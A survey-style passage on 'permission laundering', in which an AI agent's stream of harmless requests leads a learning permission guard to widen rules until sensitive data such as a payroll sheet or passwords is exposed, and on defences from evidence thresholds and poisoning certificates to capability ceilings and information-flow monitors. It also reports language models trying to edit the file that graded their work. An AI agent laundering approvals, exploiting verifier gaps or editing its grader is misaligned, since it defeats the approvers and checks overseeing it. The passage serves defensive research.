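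Participants who wrote rules mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for reading private data, although every such action in the study was overreach. When the assistant later asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 who had chosen "ask" said yes. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

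These approval rates don't directly measure how often people make mistakes, because the experiment counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, and participants may have been happy with some of these actions. For example, at least 84% of those asked in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The simulated day also lasted only a few minutes, so participants had little to lose and little time to get tired. The difference between user-written rules and deciding on every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review did not.

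Fatigue appears more clearly in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Others approved requests without much thought because they had a deadline. The study also cites a report that users of one coding agent approve 93% of its requests. The rate may be high because most requests are harmless, but users who approve nearly everything get little practice at refusing.

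About 77% of the practitioners surveyed check requests more closely if they involve writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% do so if a request is unexpected. A launderer's requests would raise neither concern, because they are harmless and a steady series of them makes the next one seem familiar. Almost a third of respondents also said they supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, so the same run of harmless requests could both mislead the guard and make the approver less attentive.

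According to the study, designers should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. This is a serious problem for the cautious guard, which treats each approval as proof that the missing features don't matter.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The study recommends letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

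Something similar would greatly reduce the number of questions the library's guard has to ask. Suppose that whenever the manager refused a request, she named one required feature it lacked. The guard could then refuse every later request without that feature. Every answer except the first approval would settle at least one feature as either required or unnecessary. With 20 features, the guard would need at most 21 questions, which would leave her time to read each one properly. If she named the wrong feature, the guard would refuse some acceptable requests, but it would not make a false allow.

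## Which safeguards let a guard keep learning?

The safeguards that work best against laundering use evidence the agent didn't choose, or stop permissions from outlasting a task. Waiting for more approvals is much less effective, because an agent that supplies most of the evidence can supply as many harmless approvals as the guard requires.

### Waiting for enough evidence

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps writing new rules but uses a rule to decide real cases only once enough evidence supports it. A language model converts each action into a record with eight fields: who is acting, the action, the data, the recipient, the purpose, the authorisation, the context and the tool. Each field takes values from a fixed list, and the model enters "unknown" when a value can't be determined. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision, such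 as refusing to send confidential data to an outside recipient. If the model records a payroll sheet as public data, the rules will reliably produce the wrong decision.

After each round of use, the guard receives feedback on some of its decisions. A stronger language model then proposes adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules. Ordinary software rejects any resulting set in which two rules could give opposite decisions on the same action. The guard chooses one of the remaining sets that balances correcting recent mistakes against preserving earlier correct decisions.

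A new rule still has no effect at this point. Suppose that s labelled cases agree with its decision and c contradict it. The guard starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After seeing the cases, it describes the rule's error rate q by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1:

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

By default, the rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 0.05. Without contradictions, the median is

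1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

The median is about 0.052 after 12 supporting cases and 0.048 after 13 (the median of Beta(1, 14)), so the thirteenth case activates the rule. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule. When no active rule applies, a language model can decide.

The median is a lenient standard. After 13 cases, the formula still leaves a 49% chance that the error rate is above 5% and a 23% chance that it is above 10%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could take effect with little feedback. An operator who wanted 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5% would need 58 cases.

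The researchers tested the guard on recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks. By the last round, its active rules covered between 80% and 89% of new actions. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to "allow" and "refuse" decisions. Across all three benchmarks combined, the guard scored 0.86 on the actions its rules covered, and the best alternative scored 0.80 on the same actions. In a separate comparison over all actions, removing the evidence threshold lowered the score by 0.03, and removing the software checks lowered it by 0.13.

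The guard also coped with false feedback. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the labels, it scored 0.81, while the best rival that stores lessons as text scored 0.77. In another test, they corrupted 10% of the labels, all on prompt injection cases. The guard's score still rose from 0.68 to 0.83 over the rounds, though the best alternative was close at 0.81.

Laundering is a different threat. Correct labels on similar cases contradict false ones, but nothing in the record contradicts a launderer's.

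### Why 13 approvals can prove little

The Beta calculation treats the supporting cases as typical of everything the rule covers. Suppose the developer's guard is considering the rule "allow actions inside the project folder". Thirteen approvals of harmless edits would activate it, although none of them is evidence about passwords. The edits could even be identical, because the guard counts each labelled observation separately.

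The software checks wouldn't help here. A rule against revealing passwords would conflict with the new "inside" rule and block it, but the guard has no reason to write one until the developer refuses a request for a password. Comparing the new rule with earlier decisions would also find no conflict, because the record contains no decisions about passwords in the folder.

Operators can set a stricter limit for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them. If an allow rule's median error rate had to be at most 0.01, the rule would need 68 supporting cases. The stricter limit makes ordinary mistakes less likely, but an agent that makes ten harmless requests a day would reach 68 in a week.

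Nguyen and colleagues point out another weakness in their threshold. The language model writes a rule to fit past cases, and the guard then counts the same cases as support, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. They suggest counting only cases that the model didn't use, or cases that arrive after it writes the rule. A launderer would then have to make 13 more harmless requests.

To deactivate bad rules, a guard also needs feedback on actions it has allowed. In most tests, the guard received labels for a random half of all actions, including those its rules had already decided. If a guard stops consulting the approver once a rule is active, it may never receive a label that contradicts the rule and would deactivate it.

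### Requiring support in every part of a rule's scope

A better threshold requires enough approvals in each part of a rule's scope. Suppose the developer's guard also records whether an action reads or changes a file. The rule "inside" then has four parts: reading and changing, each with and without secrets. At 13 cases each, the rule needs 52 approvals, or 272 with the stricter limit. The agent can easily collect approvals for the two parts without secrets, but the developer would refuse requests in the other two, so the rule never becomes active, however many harmless requests the agent makes.

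The reliability measure described earlier works similarly, and Cotrini Jimenez gives practical settings for it. Ignoring parts that contain less than about 1% of all possible requests worked well in tests on real logs. In each remaining part, the share of requests with a recorded approval had to be at least as high as the share among all possible requests. The method counts a repeated request only once, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a request.

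The minimum size can let a harmful rule through. With these settings, the guard in the architects' office would ignore parts with fewer than 3 of the 300 possible mailings. It would reject "any attachment to any known contact", because the Staff folder accounts for 50 mailings and has no approvals. It would accept "anything from Projects", which is harmless. But it would also accept "anything to this supplier", which covers six mailings, one from each folder. The Staff part of that rule is a single mailing, so the guard would ignore it, and the payroll sheet could still go to the supplier.

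The four approvals would now lead to 4 false allows instead of 50. Lowering the minimum size to one mailing would prevent those too, but the guard would then allow only the four mailings the owner had already approved. This is a harsh test for a method designed for logs with thousands of users and permissions, but a small office may have no better record.

Requiring support in every part of a rule also takes a lot of evidence. The number of parts doubles with each yes-or-no feature that the rule leaves open, so a rule with ten open features has 1,024 parts and needs 13,312 approvals, or 13 per part. Rare actions take longest, because a part that accounts for 2% of ordinary requests reaches 13 cases only after about 650 requests.

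Checking one feature at a time would need far fewer cases but would miss harmful combinations. It wouldn't catch the earlier mistake at the library, where the manager had approved one request with personal data and another that left the library's systems, but never a request with both features.

The guard can also only divide a rule's scope by features it records. If it records both test passwords and real ones as "secrets", the developer may correctly approve 13 requests for test passwords, and the guard will then let the agent read the real ones.

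### Questions that the guard composes

A guard can fill the gaps in its record by asking about actions that the agent hasn't requested. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several kinds of question a learner can ask, including the *membership query*, in which the learner chooses a case and asks whether it belongs to the set it is trying to learn. A guard would ask whether the approver would accept an action it chose.

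Two such questions would supply the two refusals missing from the developer's original example. The guard would ask her whether the agent may read a password inside the project folder and whether it may edit a harmless file outside it. She would answer no to both, which would rule out every limit except the one she intended.

The library's guard can be almost as efficient. Suppose the manager has approved a request with all 20 features, and accepts any request that has the features she requires. The guard asks her about the same request 20 times, leaving out a different feature each time. Her answers show which features she requires, and the agent can't influence any of the questions. By contrast, an agent could make the cautious guard in the previous section ask more than 165,000 questions.

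The guard needs so few questions because the manager's rule is a simple list of required features. If any combination of features could matter, the guard would have to ask about every type of action separately. With ten features and two types already settled, that would take 1,022 questions. A guard could reduce the number by asking only when it is about to widen what it allows, and only about actions the new rule would add. In the architects' office, two questions would have been enough, one for each folder the assistant had avoided.

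Some combinations of features don't describe anything real. The manager has probably never seen a loan renewal outside the library's systems, so she would have to guess what the question meant. People may also answer hypothetical questions carelessly, since nothing happens immediately if they say yes. A mistaken yes would remove a requirement, just as a mistaken approval does.

Questions about real files and contacts are easier to understand, but the agent can influence the answers by creating the examples the guard uses. Suppose the agent has saved a staff phone list in the Staff folder. If the guard asks about that file, the owner may say yes, and the guard may apply her answer to the payroll sheet. The guard should therefore choose examples that the agent didn't create, and ask about the most sensitive ones first.

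### Testing a rule before storing it

A guard can test a new rule on invented cases instead of asking a person. Noor and Jiang tried two repairs on SED, a contrasting example and an automatic check of each new rule. Both use cases from outside the agent's record.

The automatic check doesn't need a person to choose an example:

1. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack. It sees only the attack and the proposed rule.
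2. A simple program looks for rules that refuse a type of action regardless of who requested it. A language model also judges whether the rule would refuse any of the eight requests.
3. If either test finds a problem, the rule-writing model gets up to two attempts to narrow the rule.
4. The system stores the narrowed rule if it passes the tests and still detects the original attack.

Of the 25 rules that went through this process, 15 were already narrow enough, the model narrowed nine, and one remained too broad. The invented requests covered situations that a single example could miss. In a task that required adding several people to channels at once, the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the automatic check and 3 of 10 with the contrasting example.

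A guard could reverse this check to protect against laundering. Before storing a rule that allows actions, the guard would invent harmful requests and test whether the rule lets them through. This could work even if the agent had supplied the entire record, because the guard would write the requests itself. For the rule "inside", a language model would probably think of reading passwords, but it is less likely to guess that an owner objects to one particular recipient. If each invented request independently has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, eight requests have an 83% chance of revealing it. If each has only a 5% chance, the total falls to 34%.

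The reversed check would also have to treat failures differently. When both attempts at narrowing fail, Noor and Jiang's system keeps the narrowest rule that still detects the attack, which may cause some over-refusals. An allow rule that is too broad would instead cause false allows, so the guard should discard it and keep consulting the approver.

### Certificates against poisoned examples

A *poisoning certificate* is a proof that a decision would stay the same if an attacker had added or removed up to a certain number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by dividing the examples into groups, using a fixed formula that depends only on each example's content. A separate classifier learns from each group, and the classifiers vote.

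Each added or removed example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 20 of 25 classifiers vote to refuse an action, an attacker would have to change eight votes to get it allowed, so the decision is safe against seven added or removed examples. In tests on pictures of handwritten digits, the method protected at least half of its answers against more than 500 added pictures. On a harder set of photographs, it could guarantee the same protection against only nine added pictures.

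The proof holds whether or not the added examples have correct labels, so in principle it covers laundering. But if every group needs at least one example, there can't be more groups than examples, and changing just over half the votes overturns even a unanimous decision. The certificate therefore can't cover an agent that supplied more than half of the record.

A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose the developer's guard divides its 40 approvals and one refusal among five groups. Four groups contain no refusals, so the shortest rule that fits each of them is to allow everything. The classifiers vote four to one to let the agent read passwords outside the project folder, the one action the developer refused. The certificate correctly guarantees that adding or removing any single example wouldn't change this decision.

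Later methods give stronger guarantees, but these still hold only if the attacker controls a limited share of the evidence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this method and the earlier one it improves on are within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if the conjecture is true and their classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the classifiers to measure how well they resist false labels.

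In practice, voting can give more protection than it guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of the examples used to teach a language model people's preferences. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against 20 models that voted. However, the other 90% of the examples were honest.

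Dividing a small record can also make a guard much less accurate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that dividing sparse labels among 100 classifiers reduced accuracy to just over 20%, even without an attack. Letting each classifier also use unlabelled data brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80%. Levine and Feizi use a similar technique against false labels, but assume that the unlabelled data is trustworthy. A guard can't assume this if the agent also chose the unlabelled requests.

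Most certificates assume that the attacker prepares all the poisoned examples in advance, but an agent can watch the guard's decisions and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides guarantees against adaptive attackers for learners that estimate an average or draw a linear boundary. These guarantees would suit a guard like the bakery's, but they assume a fixed probability that each new example comes from the attacker, and for a guard with a single agent that probability could be 100%.

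*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) assumes a limit on when the poisoning began or how long it lasted, rather than on how many examples it involved. This could help if an outsider took control of an agent for a week, even if the agent made thousands of requests. It wouldn't help against an agent that had been choosing its requests to influence the guard since the first day.

### Learning from several agents

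A guard that oversees several agents can limit how much each contributes. If a rule needs 13 supporting cases and no agent may supply more than four, at least four agents must support the rule before it becomes active.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) explains why separate data sources help. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the examples from a single source, no learner can get arbitrarily close to the best rule, even with unlimited data. With several sources, a learner can get arbitrarily close if the attacker controls fewer than half of them and each source keeps supplying more data. Adding more sources instead may not help. The learner also has to keep the sources separate, because merging them into one dataset loses the guarantee.

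A guard could combine this idea with voting by training a separate classifier on each agent's record. Each agent would then control only one vote, however many requests it made. If the classifiers for 15 agents voted unanimously, up to seven corrupt agents couldn't have changed the result.

These guarantees assume that the honest sources provide similar data and that the same answers are right for all of them. Approvers often disagree, as Wu and colleagues found with account credentials, so a guard trained on their pooled decisions might allow something that a particular owner would refuse. Konstantinov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sources had different kinds of cases, and a learner could find a good rule for each source but no single rule that was reliable for all of them.

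The agents also have to be independent. If 15 agents run on one model that learned in training to seek easy approvals, they may all avoid the same folder. An agent that can start other agents could even create its own supporters. Basing the limit on the people who assign the tasks would be safer, but a small office may have only one such person.

### Permissions that expire

Expiry limits how long an agent can use a false allow, but it doesn't prevent laundering. Suppose each learned rule lapses after 30 days and needs 13 new approvals. An agent could no longer wait months before using a permission, but it could repeat the same harmless requests to regain it. The approver would have to answer about 156 requests a year for each rule. With 20 rules, that would be more than 3,100 a year, or about eight or nine a day.

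Refusals should last longer than approvals. If the developer's refusal expired too, the agent could wait until the guard had only approvals to learn from, and the shortest rule that fits those would allow everything. The drawback of keeping refusals is that the guard may continue to block actions after the developer has changed her mind.

A guard can also end permissions when each task ends. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets people or a language model write a policy that specifies which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. The policy can change during the task. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a company, the policy can restrict payments to the company's account once a trusted tool has looked up the account number.

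Policies can widen during a task. In one example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies for a company website found a link to someone's blog, so the policy had to let it visit the blog. An agent might be able to steer such changes, but a permission gained this way doesn't carry over to later tasks, because the model writes a new policy from the user's next request.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, combining hand-written and model-written policies reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. The rate rose to 4.0% when attackers also targeted the model that wrote the policies. On another benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without protection, 7.3% with model-written policies and 0% with hand-written ones. Shi and colleagues use a model to write policies because writing one by hand for every task would be tedious.

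*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system called PAuth, which treats the user's task as permission for exactly the actions it requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay off a quarter of a balance owed at Bank A from an account at Bank B. Bank B uses a language model to work out from the user's words what payment to expect. Bank A reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure so that the agent can't change it. A payment of $100 then goes through, but one of $101 triggers a question to the user. The permission ends with the task, so a long series of correct payments doesn't make a wrong one acceptable.

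In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from what the user had asked for. Of the ordinary tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, which users would otherwise have had to approve one by one. PAuth can therefore reduce the number of questions, provided the user states the task precisely and checks it before submitting, and the services interpret it correctly and report their own data truthfully. An instruction such as "deal with today's mail" doesn't specify attachments or recipients, so the user would probably have to add details or answer many questions.

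*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a reviewed list, rather than a model's interpretation of the task, to specify the actions and resources permitted for each task. The agent's model can't write or expand the list, which keeps the agent from influencing its own permissions, but someone has to prepare and review a list for every task.

Task-bound permissions resist laundering because they don't turn past approvals into lasting rules. For the same reason, a guard that relies on them doesn't learn what a user would accept in later tasks.

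The table compares the safeguards. The last column shows whether each one still works when the agent supplies most of the evidence.

| Safeguard | Main assumption | Price | Works with evidence mostly from the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold | Supporting cases are typical of everything the rule covers | At least 13 labelled cases per rule by default | No |
| Support in every part of the scope | The guard records the features that matter, and no harmful part is too small to count | 13 cases per part, with twice as many parts for each open feature | Yes, within these limits |
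| Questions the guard composes | The approver understands invented cases and answers correctly | One question per feature for simple rules, and far more for complex ones | Yes |
| Testing rules on invented cases | A language model can think of the harmful case | Extra model calls and some rejected good rules | Yes, if it finds the harmful case |
| Poisoning certificates | The attacker supplied only a limited share of the record | Lower accuracy when the record is small | No |
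| Pooling across agents | Most agents are honest and independent, and their approvers agree | Shared records and less attention to individual preferences | Yes, if no agent dominates the pool |
| Expiring rules | A false allow does little harm before it expires | Repeated questions | Only by limiting how long a mistake lasts |
| Task-bound permissions | The task is precise and the system interprets it correctly | More detailed instructions or more questions, and no learning between tasks | Yes |

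## Is it enough to forbid the guard to widen anything on its own?

Forbidding the guard to widen anything on its own sets a firm limit on what it can allow, as long as something can reliably check actions against that limit. But the guard can still learn a wrong rule within the limit, and the person who can raise the limit can draw the same wrong conclusion from the agent's requests as a guard would.

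### Gaining access through permitted steps

In computer security, *privilege escalation* means that a user or program gains access that nobody meant it to have. On a shared computer, someone might exploit a faulty program to read another user's files or take over the administrator's powers. On a phone, one app can read a password and pass it to a second app, which has internet access and sends it out. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation for AI agents as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. This standard, known as least privilege, is stricter than the true limit.

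Some escalation needs no faulty code. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, which held usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

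The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. His remedy is a *capability*, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

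A learning guard is also a kind of deputy, since it uses the approver's authority to answer requests the agent writes. But capabilities alone wouldn't stop laundering. The compiler at Tymshare applied the wrong authority under rules that stayed the same, whereas in the architects' office the guard's rule itself changes, so the guard would issue the assistant a valid capability for the payroll sheet.

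### Predicting where a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can predict which rights a user might eventually gain. They describe a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that file. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present before it adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

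The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a right into a cell that didn't already contain it. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving out people who could pass the right on but can be trusted not to, because including them would make the answer trivially yes.

They proved that the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every system. The proof uses a set of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's memory, the rights in the table record the symbols stored there, and each command performs one step. A certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will.

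Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired two errors in other parts of the original paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that it holds for the question an office would care about, which is whether a particular user can gain a particular right to a particular file.

The question is decidable in some more restricted systems. If commands can't create new users or files, an algorithm can answer it, but probably takes exponential time. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* says that in systems where nothing is deleted, the question is decidable if each command checks for only one right, but undecidable if commands can check for two.

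The take-grant model is restricted enough to make the question easy. It represents a system as a network of users, programs and files, connected by rights, and has only four rules:

- *Take*: if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- *Grant*: if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- *Create*: a user or program can create something new and have any rights over it.
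- *Remove*: a user or program can give up its own rights.

Suppose the office's assistant has the "take" right over a backup program that can read the Staff folder. The assistant can then gain the right to read that folder, although nobody who had the right gave it away. Bishop calls this theft. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a way to check whether a program can gain a right, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

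### What a learning guard adds

In these models, commands can change the table but not the commands themselves, whereas a learning guard's rule can change. The safety question is then whether any series of acceptable requests could produce a record H for which the allowance g(H) includes an action outside the true limit.

If the guard can be any program, this question is undecidable too. A guard could, after each request, run some other program for as many steps as there are requests on record, and allow the payroll sheet once that program has finished. This guard always reaches a decision, but it will eventually allow the payroll sheet only if the other program finishes, and no algorithm can predict that for every program.

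Nobody would build such a guard, and simple learners are much easier to analyse. The developer's guard has only 16 possible rules, and a short proof covers everything the library's guard could learn. A guard that puts past decisions into a language model's prompt may offer no such shortcut. With 250 acceptable mailings, the office would have to test 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, possible series of just four requests.

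Without learning, the office has to check only 300 mailings against a fixed rule. If the assistant can also share folders or create accounts, rights can still spread, but the answer is quick to find as long as the sharing rules are as simple as those of take-grant.

A complete ban on widening would also remove the benefit of having a learning guard. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let an agent's permissions grow, but only beneath a fixed ceiling B. If Qₜ is the allowance the system proposes at time t, the actual allowance is

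Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B

An action must be in both sets to get through, so the owner can find the worst possible result by examining B alone, however the guard learns.

### Governed individuation

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent can keep learning but can't raise its own ceiling. The operator, who is responsible for the system, writes down the agent's purpose, prohibitions and ceiling. Software then computes a *hash* of this text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Anyone can recompute the hash when the agent starts and confirm that the ceiling is still the one the operator approved.

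The ceiling lists effects, such as changing program code, reading a secret or altering the guard's policy. Before an action runs, a *verifier* determines its possible effects, and the guard allows the action only if all of them are within the ceiling. Renaming a harmful action therefore makes no difference if the verifier identifies the action's effects.

The agent's memory, skills and model can change, but none of them can write to the ceiling, the verifier or the guard. They affect only which actions the agent proposes. Lowering the ceiling doesn't require a signature, but raising it requires the operator's digital signature, which covers the old hash, the new text, the reason and the time, so nobody can reuse it for a different change. Replacing one permission with another also requires a signature, because it adds a new permission.

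This goes further than Zhang and Zhang's design, because the guard itself learns nothing. It allows everything beneath the ceiling from the start.

### The conservation theorem

Qin and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that any action exceeds the ceiling during a run of n checks:

P(some action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the probability that the verifier underestimates an action's effects at least once. The second is the probability that an action bypasses the guard because of a software fault. The third is the probability that someone substitutes a different ceiling without the hash revealing it.

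The proof has four steps:

1. Unless an action bypassed the guard, it ran because the verifier judged its effects to be within the ceiling.
2. If the verifier never underestimates effects, the action's real effects were also within the ceiling.
3. The agent's learning can't change the ceiling, the verifier or the guard, so the first two steps hold whatever the agent learns.
4. An action can therefore exceed the ceiling only through one of the three failures, and the probability that at least one of them happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities.

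No term depends on how good the agent's learned rules are. An agent that has learned completely wrong rules about what is safe proposes more actions that the guard refuses, but it gains no access.

However, the first term can be large. If the verifier has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake on each check, the probability of at least one mistake is about 10% over 1,000 actions and 63% over 10,000. An agent that learns can raise this probability by finding a type of action that the verifier misjudges and proposing it again. The theorem covers such agents only if δ_A(n) allows for the worst possible choice of actions, so an error rate measured on ordinary work would be too low.

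### How well did it work?

Qin and colleagues gave two small language models software to repair and repeatedly told them that their work was still failing a check. Each model tried to edit the file that graded its work in all 12 runs of its hardest type of task. Across all tasks, the two models tried this in 27% and 31% of runs. With the guard in place, none of these edits went through. The guard may also have helped on one type of task, where one model found a proper repair in 12 of 12 runs with it and 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model succeeded with or without the guard.

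The researchers then tested four designs for the verifier on 32 forbidden actions.

| How the verifier judges an action | Share of forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|
| By its name and stated purpose | 0.75 |
| By searching its text for forbidden terms | 0.50 |
| By working out in advance which file it refers to | 0.25 |
| By also tracking which files it opens as it runs | 0.00 |

The results support judging actions by what they do, but they don't show that the best design is close to perfect. Even if the 32 cases were a random sample, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. But the cases were eight methods, each repeated for four kinds of forbidden effect, and the results were the same for all four kinds. With only eight independent cases, the upper limit would be about 31%. Every case was also forbidden, so a verifier that refused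 everything would have scored 0.00 too.

Another experiment tested whether agents could learn from refusals to make fewer forbidden proposals. A language model summarised past refusals as a general principle, which the agent consulted on new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for one model, from 43% to 26% for another and from 55% to 43% for a third. But each model had only seven new tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. Mixing up the reasons for the refusals worked as well or better, so the agents had probably learned general caution.

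In another test, the model that had improved most also held back from 26% of permitted actions. Under this design, a bad lesson makes the agent less useful without giving it more access.

### Can anything judge effects reliably?

The theorem assumes a verifier that almost never underestimates an action's effects. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't built one for every kind of action, and that doing so is impossible in general. They argue that the theorem still makes the problem smaller, because an operator has to establish only that one fixed verifier is sound, rather than that everything a changing agent learns is safe. Establishing that the verifier is sound doesn't become a bigger task as the agent learns.

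This is an advantage, but a more capable agent is likely to be better at finding the verifier's mistakes. The list of effects also has to include the distinctions that matter to the approver. If the office's ceiling lists only "send an attachment to a known contact", even a perfect verifier will let the payroll sheet through. But it is harder for software to check whether an attachment contains salaries than whether an action changes a particular file.

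### When harmless actions combine

Two permitted actions can do harm together. An agent might be allowed to read secrets so that it can log in to a service, and to send data over the network so that it can fetch documents. With both permissions, it can read a secret and then send it out.

Qin and colleagues reply with a second theorem. When the agent combines actions into a new skill, the verifier must count the effects of each part and any effect that arises from combining them, such as the flow of a secret to the network. If the ceiling doesn't include that flow, the guard refuses the skill. They prove that the agent can then build any number of skills without exceeding the ceiling. The proof assumes that the verifier judges the effects of single actions correctly, and shows that its judgments remain correct for each way of combining them.

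The theorem leaves the difficult part to the verifier, which has to detect every harmful combination of actions. If an agent reads a secret on Monday and sends a message on Friday, the verifier also has to trace where the message's contents came from. Zhang and Zhang state that their guarantee doesn't cover information that flows between separately permitted actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file's name looks ordinary. The monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can connect the report to the invoice data. It assumes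 that a new file may contain something from every file used to make it. If its records are incomplete, it reports the result as unknown, and the guard blocks the action.

The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the monitor still missed about 13 violations, so it is far from the near-perfect verifier that the theorem requires.

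### Room beneath the ceiling

Under the conservation theorem, every action beneath the ceiling counts as authorised, including actions beyond the true limit that the approver would refuse. If a guard learns beneath the ceiling, an agent can still launder permissions there.

The table shows four possible ceilings for the architects' office. The owner would accept 250 of the 300 possible mailings. Mailings above the ceiling always go to her.

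| Ceiling | Mailings beneath it | Possible false allows | Acceptable mailings that always go to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Projects folder | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Any folder, but only to the 20 clients | 120 | 20 | 150 |
| Any folder except Staff | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Any folder, to any known contact | 300 | 50 | 0 |

The third ceiling is ideal, but the owner can choose it only if she already knows exactly what she would refuse. It may also stop being ideal, because "any folder except Staff" will include a folder for job applications if she creates one next month. A ceiling that lists the permitted folders would leave the new one out until she added it, but she would have to answer more questions.

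Zhang and Zhang name this as a central limitation of their design, because a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work. They explain that good behaviour can't solve it, because if the agent can produce the evidence that earns it more access, such as successful tasks or passed tests, the ceiling is the only firm guarantee. A stronger guarantee needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a new decision by a person.

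Zhang and Zhang add a second safeguard, which suspends permissions when the agent or its task changes in a way the user didn't agree to in advance. For example, it might suspend them when a coding agent gains a new tool or moves from testing a program to publishing it. This would limit how long an agent could use laundered permissions, but the agent could still collect harmless approvals without triggering a suspension. They present a formal model and haven't yet tested it.

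### Mandatory access control

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and the programs it governs can't override it. Each tool has fixed labels that describe, for example, how sensitive it is and whether its output can be trusted. SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and checks it against policies that prohibit certain paths.

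This lets SEAgent stop a confused deputy among agents. In one example, a user installs a web-search agent from an unverified source. That agent can't open the front door, so it asks the agent that controls the lock to do it. A guard that checked only the lock agent's permissions would allow the request. SEAgent blocks the request after tracing it back to the unverified agent.

In tests with planted instructions, SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.1% to 0% on AgentDojo, and to 0% on a second benchmark. Overall, it made the agent modestly less useful. In one test of ordinary tasks, the agent made 68.3% of its tool calls correctly with SEAgent and 73.0% without it. The evidence for the confused deputy defence comes from worked examples, because no large benchmark existed for testing it.

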